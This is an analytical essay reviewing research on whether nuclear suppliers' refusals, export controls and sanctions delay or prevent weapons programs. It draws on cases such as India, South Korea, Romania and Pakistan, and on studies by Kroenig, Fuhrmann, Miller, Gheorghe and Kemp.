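Kroenig's evidence implies that refusing to supply sensitive plants, weapon designs and training could greatly slow or even stop a government that wants the bomb. This works only if every capable supplier refuses, and Pakistan got help from both France and China. Refusal also matters less against industrial countries, since six of the nine nuclear states in Kroenig's study succeeded without the kind of help he counts. He studied deliberate help from governments, while much export licensing deals with individual machines and parts that also have civilian uses. His estimate that sensitive assistance increases risk by 338 percent is therefore little help in estimating how much delay a government causes by blocking one machine tool.

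If Montgomery is right, refusing help delays the buyer less than Kroenig's figures suggest, and it might push the buyer toward a simpler technology that it can master sooner. But he still thinks export controls can hold back a country that cannot make its own parts, because it depends on foreign suppliers for them. He credits such controls with part of the delay experienced by customers of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network sold centrifuge technology abroad. Montgomery also asks whether selling can sometimes give a supplier more leverage than refusing, because the buyer becomes dependent and the supplier can watch what it does with the goods.

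The two agree that tacit knowledge matters, and the cases suggest that help works best when skilled people come with the equipment. France built the plants at Dimona and trained Israeli scientists, and Soviet specialists trained Chinese technicians. Khan's customers got incomplete plans and used or broken parts, without the experience needed to make them work. Withholding training and on-site engineers therefore probably delays a program more than withholding drawings alone.

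## Civilian nuclear cooperation and the risk of weapons programs

Kroenig's data exclude civilian cooperation, which makes up most nuclear trade. Suppliers sell power stations, research reactors and fuel, and they train foreign scientists. If this cooperation also helps governments build bombs, suppliers need to restrict more than enrichment and reprocessing plants.

India's case shows that civilian nuclear cooperation can help a weapons program. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier insisted on inspections. India then built its own reprocessing plant, separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in its 1974 nuclear explosion. Kroenig counts India among the states that succeeded without help, because Canada supplied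 neither a reprocessing plant nor a weapon design. But without the Canadian reactor, India would have needed another source of plutonium.

### Fuhrmann's case against peaceful assistance

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that civilian nuclear assistance generally raises the risk of proliferation. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries that received help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons program and to finish one, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for help that suppliers tend to regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing research and power reactors. Fuhrmann adds short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

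The argument is that civilian nuclear assistance makes a weapons program cheaper to start, because it trains physicists and engineers who could later work on a bomb. A government that feels safe has little reason to take advantage of this, but one that fears a neighbor may decide that it can now build a bomb.

A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign such agreements, because a power program gives it a respectable excuse to buy nuclear equipment. This may explain part of the pattern. In such cases, the agreements would come before the weapons program without causing it.

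Suppliers also choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), a companion study, finds that they mostly help allies, enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. Concern about proliferation explains very little of their behavior. As in Kroenig's study, help to an enemy's enemy may look more dangerous than it is, because the buyer already had a reason to want the bomb. Help to allies should distort the result in the opposite direction, because the supplier's protection reduces an ally's need for a bomb.

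Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal a year later, in *Correspondence* (2010). Fuhrmann's 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, extends the work by separating the agreements by type. According to Miller, the book finds that countries with agreements on nuclear power in particular were more likely to pursue weapons.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) examines another channel, the technical aid that the IAEA gives its members. Some of this aid concerns the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. According to Miller's summary, states that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Here too, governments already planning a weapon may be the ones that request such aid. If so, a request is a useful warning, but refusing it might not slow the program much.

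Civilian nuclear help can also weaken a weapons program. Hymans describes how Yugoslavia received very generous peaceful assistance from the United States, the Soviet Union and European states while export controls were minimal. He applies the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people unhappy with an organization can leave, complain or stay loyal. Yugoslav scientists with foreign contacts could more easily leave or object, and fewer of them simply obeyed Tito's government, which Hymans argues hastened the program's collapse. Yugoslavia is only one case, but it is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's argument because the help was large and came with few conditions.

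### Miller's comparison of countries with power reactors

Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) studies reactors instead of agreements. Miller counts a country as having an energy program if it has a power reactor operating or under construction. He takes his list of weapons programs from the political scientist Christopher Way, who counts a country as pursuing the bomb once it takes an important step toward it, such as a cabinet-level decision.

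Miller finds 28 countries that had nuclear energy programs and never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. That count slightly overstates the support for his case. Seven of the 28 inherited their reactors at independence and four never finished the ones they started, so 17 built and completed their own. The count also lists Czechoslovakia and its two successor states separately.

Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity. Only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had begun building a power reactor before their weapons program, and only Argentina had one running. Scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. Iran had suspended work on its reactor at Bushehr by the time its weapons program began.

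The table gives his main comparisons, with the counts that his percentages imply.

| Outcome | With energy program | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Started a weapons program, per country-year (operating reactors only) | 1 of 592 (0.17%) | 14 of 5,606 (0.25%) |
| Started a weapons program, per country-year (reactors operating or under construction) | 4 of 780 (0.51%) | 11 of 5,418 (0.20%) |
| Weapons program ended in a bomb | 4 of 9 (44%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
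| US intelligence underestimated the program | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 17 of 33 (51.5%) |
| US intelligence overestimated the program | 13 of 27 (48.1%) | 5 of 33 (15.2%) |
| Under US nonproliferation sanctions, per country-year of pursuit | 29% | 8.9% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparisons of program starts rest on only fifteen events. One more start among countries with operating reactors would have doubled their rate and put it above the rate for other countries. Under the broader definition, countries with energy programs were about two and a half times as likely as other countries to start a weapons program in a given year. A rough 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from 0.8 to 8, so the raw figures are consistent with both no effect and a very large one.

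Countries with reactors are richer and more industrial than most, which could explain a higher rate of weapons programs. Miller therefore fits logistic regressions, which estimate how much a feature changes the odds of an event:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α + βE + γX

Here p is the yearly chance of starting a weapons program, E is 1 for a country with an energy program and 0 otherwise, and X stands for the other variables in the model. The odds ratio is e^β, which for events this rare is almost the same as the ratio of the yearly chances. In the model that uses the broad definition of an energy program and adjusts for income and industry, the odds ratio is 1.4 for having an energy program and 7.24 for industrial capacity.

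In nine models using three measures of energy programs, seven estimates were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Miller deliberately did not adjust for cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance or membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If reactors lead a country to acquire technology and training that lead to a bomb, adjusting for these factors would hide part of the reactors' effect. Leaving them out should have made a link easier to find.

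Miller acknowledges that with so few cases a real effect could go undetected, but argues that a large one would probably have produced large positive estimates. That is a fair argument against the view that power reactors routinely lead to bombs. It is much weaker against the claim that reactors raise the risk by half, because fifteen events could easily be too few to detect an effect of that size.

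The comparison of finished programs bears more directly on delay but is even less certain. Miller counts North Korea as having no energy program, because work on its only two power reactors, begun by an American-led consortium in 2002, stopped a year later. Counting it as having one changes the success rates to 50 percent with an energy program and about 29 percent without. Using other scholars' lists of weapons programs mostly removes or reverses the difference. None of these figures measures how long the programs took.

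### Detection and the cost of sanctions

An energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build, but Miller argues that it also makes one politically harder, which would explain why he finds so little effect.

A country building power reactors buys from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies a chance to watch or infiltrate the program. Its reactors and research centers are easy to find and are usually inspected. Miller tested whether this leads to earlier detection, using sixty declassified American assessments of fifteen countries' weapons programs that Montgomery and Adam Mount had compared with what later became known. American agencies underestimated programs far less often in countries with power reactors than in countries without them.

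American assessments were hardly more accurate for countries with nuclear energy programs (10 of 27 correct, or 37 percent) than for the rest (11 of 33, or 33 percent). The direction of the mistakes did change, as power reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious. That suspicion is enough to bring pressure on a government, even if analysts don't know what it is doing. The sixty assessments include repeated judgments of the same countries, and the U.S. government may have been more willing to declassify some than others.

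The suspicion could be badly misplaced. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to build a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely unnoticed.

Among countries pursuing nuclear weapons, those with a nuclear energy program were more than three times as likely to be under American sanctions in a given year as those without one. The difference remained after Miller adjusted for whether the countries were American allies or adversaries, and for the sanctions laws that Congress passed in the 1970s. He suggests that sanctions that fail to stop a program may still lengthen it, leaving time for the country's leader to change or its region to become safer. That would be a delay in the sense used here, but Miller does not measure it.

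Sanctions also harm these countries more. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which run on enriched uranium. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programs but only 12 made fuel rods for these reactors, so most depended on imports. A country that lost its supplier could lose part of its electricity. In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear program. Most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

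Sweden became dependent more gradually. Since the late 1940s, its government had planned to obtain plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear power. By the early 1960s its reactors relied on American heavy water, and using the reactors for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. In 1963, Swedish nuclear officials concluded that reactors using enriched American fuel made more financial sense, although they would bring American inspections. Washington kept the price of that fuel low to encourage such choices.

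These cases make the mechanism plausible, but Miller doesn't test it statistically, and he admits that he chose easy cases. Sweden and Taiwan, like his other two examples, Japan and South Korea, were friendly to the United States and had other reasons to hold back from building nuclear weapons.

Four countries with nuclear energy programs still acquired the bomb. The United States never threatened sanctions against France, which used the same reactors to generate electricity and to produce plutonium for weapons. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. Washington imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other interests took priority. Dependence on foreign suppliers therefore restrains a government only if the suppliers are willing to use that dependence as leverage.

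### Assistance as the price of treaty membership

Suppliers can also use nuclear assistance to get buyers to join nonproliferation agreements. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that studies like Fuhrmann's overlook this benefit. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made joining a condition of assistance. Drawing on case studies of governments' decisions about whether to join, Gibbons argues that the offer of nuclear technology helped persuade them, especially in the case of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the treaty accept inspections and would face more serious consequences if they later decided to build the bomb.

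Since 1978, American law has made full-scope safeguards a condition of cooperation agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. The State Department must also write an assessment of each agreement's proliferation risk, with a classified annex (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2024). The president sends the assessment to Congress with the agreement.

North Korea's record suggests that the bargain can get inspectors into a country, but may do so only after the country has made plutonium for weapons. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, the year the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a power reactor. Construction of that reactor never began, and North Korea kept building its own plutonium facilities in secret. It did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. The agency then concluded that North Korea had probably already made enough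 plutonium for one or two bombs.

*U.S. Nuclear Energy Cooperation and Partner Country Nonproliferation*, a dissertation on East Asian cases, casts more doubt on supply as leverage. It finds that Washington often changed its demands and often asked its partners for more than international rules required, which made its influence hard to maintain. It concludes that in many situations civilian cooperation was not an effective way to get what the United States wanted. This fits with Gibbons's argument, because persuading a government to sign a treaty once is easier than influencing its nuclear policy for decades.

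### Reconciling the findings

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree in large part because they count different things as help. In Miller's data, seven countries pursued weapons without a power reactor: Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria. All except China and Israel had not begun a power reactor by 2003, but signed agreements on nuclear power at some point, according to Fuhrmann's data. An agreement signed before the weapons program counts toward Fuhrmann's finding, while Miller records the same country as having no energy program, so the same case can push the two results in opposite directions.

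Miller thinks both findings can be right. A government loses little if a supplier cancels a cooperation agreement that may never have led to much, but it loses a great deal if its power stations run out of fuel. On that view, the risk is greatest when a country has trained scientists and perhaps a research reactor but no power stations to protect. India fits this description only partly, because the plutonium for its first explosion came from a research reactor but it also had power reactors.

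The conditions and timing of a sale also matter. Canada supplied India's reactor long before suppliers required inspections of all a buyer's facilities. Fuhrmann's data, which run from 1950 to 2000, combine sales made on a promise of peaceful use with sales made under strict safeguards. His average could be correct for the whole period and still overstate the risk of a sale under the later rules. Miller repeated his analysis for the years after 1968 and again found no significant effect, but he had even fewer cases to work with.

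Fuhrmann and Miller still disagree about power reactors. Fuhrmann includes reactors among the kinds of help that raise the risk, and urges the United States and other suppliers to reconsider selling them. Miller wants the United States to sell more reactors because suppliers need customers to have leverage. He also advises against demanding that every buyer publicly give up enrichment and reprocessing, since some would turn to Russia.

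Miller defends reactor sales, but his tables largely leave out the risk that a country with enrichment or reprocessing facilities will later decide to build nuclear weapons. He cites data showing that 21 countries have developed such facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had energy programs. Fear of sanctions may help restrain these governments, as he argues. But if one of them changes its mind, it will already have the part of a weapons program that suppliers can most easily delay.

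## Supplier restraint and how it slows a program

A government that wants a reprocessing plant and cannot buy one may look for another seller, pay more, settle for smaller or older equipment, or have its own engineers build the plant. All of these usually take time, but how much they delay the bomb depends on what else is holding up the program and how patient its leaders are. Much of the evidence comes from supplier restraint, where an exporting government decides against a sale that its own rules would allow.

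### From a refused sale to lost time

A determined buyer can often get around supply-side controls. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch studies the secondary effects of these controls and argues that they can still slow a program they fail to stop, because getting around them uses up time and patience.

Romania went through most of these steps. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) reconstructs its purchases from archives in several countries. Romania asked for power reactors from the Soviet Union, which preferred to help Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland. It then negotiated with half a dozen Western countries before agreeing in 1976 to buy five reactors from Canada. By 1967 Romania also wanted a reprocessing plant, and its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted to be able to build a bomb at short notice. In 1978 it bought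 hot cells, which are shielded chambers for recovering small amounts of plutonium from spent fuel. The French seller charged less than its American competitor and asked for less intrusive inspections. Turning the hot cells into an industrial plant would have required more foreign help, which Romania never found.

Romania's delay is harder to estimate. Its scientists first separated plutonium in 1985, seven years after the purchase, but Ceaușescu did not order them to do so until 1983. Delivery and construction probably took up some of the five years before his order. The rest may reflect his priorities, so blaming suppliers for all seven years would exaggerate their effect.

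Koch's book *Nuclear Decisions* (2023) argues that leaders repeatedly decide to accelerate or reverse a nuclear weapons program, rather than deciding once to build the bomb and then racing to finish it, and that these repeated decisions determine the program's speed. On this view, a workshop's year-long wait for a part matters most if it changes what the leader decides. The leader may not hear the truth about the wait, because military and scientific agencies shape their reports to suit their own interests. A nuclear agency protecting its budget could hide the damage from a refused sale, and a rival ministry could exaggerate it.

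Koch divides the nuclear age into three eras (1941 to 1964, 1965 to 1974, and 1975 to the present), with outside constraints growing heavier from one to the next. They include law, organizations and norms as well as export controls, so a slowdown between eras does not show how much the export controls contributed. Her evidence for the nine countries she studies is also uneven. For example, she bases her account of a Soviet decision to accelerate in 1942 on two secondary works that do not clearly support it.

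### How buyers play suppliers against each other

A single refusal delays a program only slightly if another supplier is eager to sell. Gheorghe offers a theory of when that happens. She divides the nuclear market into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters," the great powers that try to block dangerous sales. Suppliers mainly want market share, and each fears that a rival will win the contract by offering easier terms. Buyers can use that fear to get lower prices, better equipment and looser inspections. A buyer that plays four suppliers against each other at a time has 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210 possible combinations if it has access to ten suppliers, but only five if it has access to five.

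India needed only a few competing suppliers to get better terms. In the early 1950s it let British officials know that France had offered to build it a research reactor. In 1955 Britain supplied a better design and left India with more control over the technology. That July Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, visited Moscow while the United States was arranging its own reactor sale. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny a deal with the Soviets. An American firm also helped design the reprocessing plant that India used for its 1974 nuclear explosion, apparently without needing an export license.

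Gheorghe thinks the great powers' best defense against proliferation is a cartel whose members all follow the same rules, so that a buyer gains nothing by switching suppliers. The members stop competing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, and they sell reactors only under safeguards. She argues that without such a cartel, sanctions and even military strikes tend to fail because the buyer can buy replacements.

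Whether the great powers can maintain a cartel depends on how many there are and how fiercely they compete. A single dominant power can put pressure on every supplier. Two powers can cooperate if their rivalry is mild, but several hostile powers are likely to undermine each other.

### The blocked plants in South Korea and Taiwan

In 1969 President Nixon began pressing American allies to do more for their own defense. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, was alarmed and wanted at least the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly. His government asked Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant.

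Washington first offered South Korea a part in a multinational reprocessing center. According to Gheorghe, this gave Seoul one more offer to bargain with, so American officials turned to the sellers instead. France agreed to withdraw from the sale of its reprocessing plant if compensated. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless Seoul gave up the French plant, and the United States threatened to stop funding reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

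American analysts had estimated in 1975 that South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. After losing the French plant, South Korean scientists experimented with enrichment in a laboratory built with American help, but found they could not make enough material there for a bomb. By 1981 the new president, Chun Doo-hwan, had ended the effort, though Hymans dates the end of the weapons project to 1978. The refusal therefore led South Korea to try a weaker substitute and then to give up. Nobody can say how many years the refusal delayed a weapon, because the program ended before the ten years were up.

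But the French refusal was only one cause. The United States, which protected South Korea against the North, also coerced it by threatening to stop funding its reactors. France and Canada acted before the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had published any rules, so the case is better evidence for the effect of American pressure on particular suppliers than for the effect of the group's guidelines.

Taiwan dropped a plan for a reprocessing plant even earlier. In November 1973 its foreign minister assured the American embassy that Taiwan would not acquire one, according to a cable cited in Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). But Kroenig dates French help with reprocessing in Taiwan to 1975, and by late 1976 American diplomats were again asking about Taiwan's intentions and arranging for a team of nuclear experts to visit. Stopping one purchase had gained the United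 States about three years at most before it had to apply pressure again.

### What the counts can show

South Korea and Romania fit Gheorghe's theory, but two cases are too few to show that it holds generally, so she also counts how many states acquired nuclear weapons in each period.

| Period | Great powers | Theory predicts | New nuclear states | Average years per new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
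| 1945–1974 | Two, intense rivalry | Steep growth | 7 | 4.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, milder rivalry | Slowdown | 2 | 8 |
| 1991–2014 | One | No further growth | 1 | 24 |

South Africa gave up its weapons in the last period, so the total did not change. The counts match the predictions but are small. At the early rate, between three and four states would have acquired the bomb from 1975 to 1990. If acquisitions came at random at that rate, two or fewer would occur about 28 percent of the time, so the drop that Gheorghe links to the creation of the NSG could easily be chance.

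The later drop is more convincing. At the early rate, five or six states would have acquired nuclear weapons from 1991 to 2014, and the chance of one or none doing so would be about 2 percent. Hymans finds an earlier slowdown because he sorts projects by when they began. Gheorghe also writes that no state that began seeking the bomb in the late Cold War acquired it, but by Hymans's dates North Korea did, with a project that began in 1980.

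Many other things changed in the same years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and Congress began passing sanctions laws in the mid-1970s. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 hurt the nuclear industry and left fewer suppliers. By 1996, more than 80 percent of the suppliers that were supposed to contribute to Romania's program had left the nuclear business, according to a trade journal that Gheorghe quotes. This makes it hard to tell whether a program lacked suppliers because they refused to sell or because they had gone out of business.

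Other researchers explain the slow spread of nuclear weapons mainly by American policy. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, mainly credits a political climate that the United States created. Bell (2023) cites studies of American pressure on allies, including West Germany and Sweden, and of sanctions that deterred states from starting programs. These explanations overlap with Gheorghe's, since the American officials who pressed South Korea to give up reprocessing also pressed France not to sell it.

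Demand for nuclear weapons also changed, but Gheorghe deliberately doesn't examine why states want them. She counts twelve states from 1975 to 1980 that wanted either nuclear weapons or the ability to build them quickly, and only one aspirant in 2014. She thinks many of the twelve would probably have succeeded without the NSG. But some may have lost interest for other reasons, which would have reduced the number of new nuclear states even if suppliers had sold freely. Romania's program, for example, lost its sponsor when a revolution overthrew Ceaușescu in December 1989.

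### The gap in the suppliers' rules

Stewart found in the British archives that the NSG hardly met during the late Cold War, although Gheorghe describes it as a highly effective cartel in that period. The group held no full meetings between September 1977 and March 1991. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had wanted to keep meeting, but France objected, partly because it feared a hostile reaction from developing countries.

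The Carter administration was preoccupied with reprocessing and set up an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of nonproliferation, later told Stewart that this had put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

From the mid-1970s the suppliers had common rules for nuclear plants, but they had none for dual-use goods until 1992. This gap allows a rough before-and-after test of whether coordination matters. If it does, buying a whole plant should have become harder in those years, while buying parts should have stayed fairly easy.

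France canceled its reprocessing plants for South Korea and Pakistan, and suppliers transferred few other enrichment or reprocessing plants. Gheorghe's data cover 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants but not the trade in components, so they miss much of what buyers could still get. This may be why she considers the group effective in the same years that Stewart considers it incomplete.

British files show how slowly governments reacted without a common forum. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with ordinary industrial uses, for an enrichment plant. In October 1978 they were still deciding whether to control British inverter exports. They also had to approach the other manufacturing countries separately. Some governments later adopted their own controls, but coverage varied widely. Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have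 coordinated these controls if it had kept meeting, but does not estimate how much time the lack of meetings saved Pakistan.

Britain was cautious about approaching the Soviet Union because it feared that Moscow would exploit the matter to draw Pakistan closer. This supports Gheorghe's view that rivalry between great powers weakens export controls, but it happened in a period she describes as one of mild rivalry and strong controls. France, an American ally, was the biggest obstacle to completing the NSG's rules, and Stewart does not regard Cold War politics as a significant barrier within the group.

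The suppliers moved quickly once the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program brought them back together. A working group drew up the dual-use rules in four meetings over nine months. France dropped its objection to full-scope safeguards and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1992.

Gheorghe describes the reforms as a ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. According to Stewart, however, the suppliers could agree only to keep exercising restraint in such sales, and they continued to discuss the issue for much of the next two decades. The later part of the test is weak because few new weapons projects began after 1992 and the rules on the most sensitive plants changed less than Gheorghe suggests.

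### Programs that never began

Export controls and sanctions may also discourage governments from starting weapons programs. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller studies countries from 1950 to 2000 and concludes that American sanctions have worked mainly this way. Since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop programs already under way, but the threat of sanctions has deterred other governments from starting them.

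The threat of sanctions became credible in the 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring them and Washington began to impose them regularly. Governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection had the most to lose, so they did not start weapons programs. Those that did were mostly inward-looking and expected to survive sanctions, so sanctions were imposed mainly on the governments least likely to give in.

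In a roundtable on Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), reviewer Fuhrmann notes that by Miller's count, sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases (about 14 percent) once a program was running. He compares judging sanctions by this rate to judging a speed limit only by the drivers who receive tickets.

A study that looks only at running programs will understate the effect of outside pressure if that pressure kept some governments from starting one. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb, the threat of sanctions deters fourteen, and actual sanctions stop one of the six that go ahead. The study would find a success rate of 17 percent, although pressure had stopped fifteen of the twenty, or 75 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many governments the threat has deterred.

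Miller's theory also explains some of the exceptions. South Korea and Taiwan started their programs before Congress had made the threat credible, so the pressure surprised them. Iraq, and for a time Iran, gave in to broad international sanctions that may have hurt them more than they had expected.

Miller dates the change in American policy to about 1976, just after the suppliers began to meet, so the effects of sanctions are still hard to separate from those of supplier restraint. Julia Macdonald raises this problem in the roundtable, and Fuhrmann adds that the treaty may account for part of the change.

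Miller's best answer is his finding that, after 1976, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue the bomb. The finding holds whether or not he adjusts for treaty membership. The suppliers' rules do not easily explain this difference, because they covered all non-nuclear-weapon states. But many of the most dependent countries were also allies under American protection, so they had less need for a bomb.

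Any government that did not start a program because it expected suppliers to refuse would be a case of prevention, so it cannot be used to estimate how many years a refusal adds to a program that goes ahead.

### When denial backfires

In *Atomic Backfires* (2025), edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics, Daniel Salisbury argues that supply-side controls have drawbacks that governments overlook. According to Herzog's summary in the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?*, controls can encourage a country to make the technology itself, improve its smuggling, and deepen ties with less scrupulous suppliers. Broad restrictions can also push potential American partners toward Russia and China.

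The first three of these are also ways that denial delays a program. A country that has to build its own plant may take years longer than one that buys one, but once it succeeds, suppliers can no longer stop it by refusing to sell. Denial could therefore delay a country's first bomb but make later controls less effective.

How serious this is depends on whether home production works. In South Korea it failed, and in Romania it produced only a little plutonium. Gheorghe names North Korea and Iran as the exceptions that obtained enrichment technology from outside the NSG, and argues that few other buyers dared to try. This suggests most of the governments she studies found no easy way around the controls, though that is less reassuring if the few that did were the most determined.

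Restraint also costs the sellers money. France wanted compensation for giving up its South Korean contract. In 1978 an official in Britain's trade department doubted that controlling inverters would stop Pakistan and worried that it would damage ordinary trade. He accepted the controls because he saw no other practical way to block the export.

Supporters of controls reply that even a temporary delay gives diplomacy time to work. South Korea lost the French plant five years before Chun decided to stop, and the country changed presidents in between. Romania's government fell eleven years after it bought the hot cells. Suppliers did not plan either change of government, but each came before the country's program had produced a weapon.

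Herzog accepts that technology controls can do a lot for nonproliferation, but thinks governments should focus more on why states want nuclear weapons. He argues that a government afraid for its survival will adapt to the controls. If so, a delay is most useful when other countries use it to reduce that fear rather than only to tighten the controls.

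## Switching to another technical route

If suppliers block one route to the bomb, a program may switch to another, which limits how long the refusal can delay it. A state can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, and there are several methods of enrichment. Pakistan never received the reprocessing plant it had ordered from France and made its first bomb with enriched uranium instead. Iraq worked on several enrichment methods at once. An AI developer that cannot buy enough chips might likewise look for algorithms that need fewer.

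### How much delay remains after a switch

When suppliers block a program's preferred route, its leaders can stay on that route and make or smuggle what they cannot buy, or they can start over on a different one. If they want the bomb as soon as possible, they will choose whichever is faster. The refusal then delays them only by the extra time this option takes compared with buying what they needed for the original route.

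In an invented example, a program's preferred route would take eight years, or fourteen if suppliers refuse to sell to it. A second route, which suppliers cannot block, takes eleven years from start to finish. If suppliers refuse at the start, the program switches and finishes three years late. If they refuse in year 5, switching would mean finishing in year 16, so the program stays on its preferred route and finishes in year 14, six years late.

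| Refusal comes | Finish if it persists | Finish if it switches | Choice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Year 14 | Year 11 | Switch | 3 years |
| Year 2 | Year 14 | Year 13 | Switch | 5 years |
| Year 3 | Year 14 | Year 14 | Either | 6 years |
| Year 5 | Year 14 | Year 16 | Persist | 6 years |

The five years already spent matter only because they shorten the work that remains. In year 5 the program has three years of its original plan left plus the six that denial adds, or nine in all, against eleven for a fresh start. In general:

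delay = min(d, t + A − P)

Here d is the time denial adds to the preferred route, t is when the refusal comes, and A and P are the full lengths of the alternative and preferred routes.

Tougher controls add no further delay to a program that would switch anyway. If denial added twenty years to the original route instead of six, a program refused at the start would still switch and lose only three years, but one refused in year 5 would now switch too and lose eight. If every alternative is very slow, the program's leaders may give up.

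It would be risky for suppliers to sell at first and refuse only once the buyer has committed itself, even though a literal reading of the example supports this. By year 5 the buyer may already have the equipment it most needed, and staff who know how to use it. Some of its work may also carry over to the second route. If that saves three years, a buyer that switches in year 5 finishes in year 13, and the delay falls to five years. A government that expects a refusal can also start both routes at the beginning. It then loses a good deal of money, but it finishes in year 11 whenever the refusal comes, a delay of three years.

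*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models this problem much more fully. One side has limited means of delaying individual tasks, and the program sees which tasks are delayed and replans to finish as early as possible. In a published case with three alternative enrichment technologies, one task common to all three was a weak point however much effort went into stopping the program. If that holds for real programs, the best things to withhold are those that every route needs. The model also assumes perfect replanning, which real programs seldom manage, so denial may delay them longer than the model predicts.

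### Kemp's study of twenty countries

How long a refusal delays a program therefore depends on the state's fallback. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, examines how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium in gas form to separate its isotopes. He concludes that nearly all states now have this fallback, because they could build the basic machine, a 1960s design, without foreign help or export-controlled goods.

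According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, published the same year, seventeen of the twenty countries began with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict. Fourteen developed them far enough for weapons use without foreign help. In the programs whose dates Kemp knows, getting a basic machine ready for mass production took an average of 25 months, give or take 11. The American and British programs that began in 1960 took about 15 months, with no more than 15 technical staff. The slowest unaided program, Australia's, took almost six years, but it never had more than six people, and that time is measured to a later milestone, a set of machines working together.

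Part of the explanation is that information about centrifuges got out early. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015) recounts from declassified files how the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1960 and 1961 to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it "worth trying." But the United States had already published most of the basics, and by Kemp's account nine countries had successful programs within a decade.

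Ordinary industry also became able to meet the centrifuge's technical requirements. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was once a barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. A simple centrifuge needs few items on the control lists, so suppliers would have to rely on their catch-all rule for unlisted goods. To use it, they must already know about the program and mostly agree that it is meant for weapons. Kemp thinks the remaining limits are a government's motives and its ability to run a research program, which he believes held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

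Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. Nextgov's *Expert* reports that he thinks they still restrict more advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who largely sides with Kemp, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that Kemp also accepts controls can delay a state, because it has to develop the machine and solve its problems at home. This fits the invented example, where a fallback that suppliers cannot block limits the delay but does not eliminate it.

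A 1960 estimate by Union Carbide, the American company that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, suggests where that limit might lie. According to Burr, the company estimated that producing weapons material with centrifuges would take about five years for a highly industrialized country such as West Germany or Sweden, six and a half for a country such as Israel or Brazil, and eight for a country such as Egypt or Cuba, which would also need help from an industrialized country. To take an invented figure, suppose a country in the middle group could have bought a plant and produced the material in four years. If Union Carbide was right, refusing the sale at the start would have delayed it by at most two and a half years.

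### Why so few of these countries built bombs

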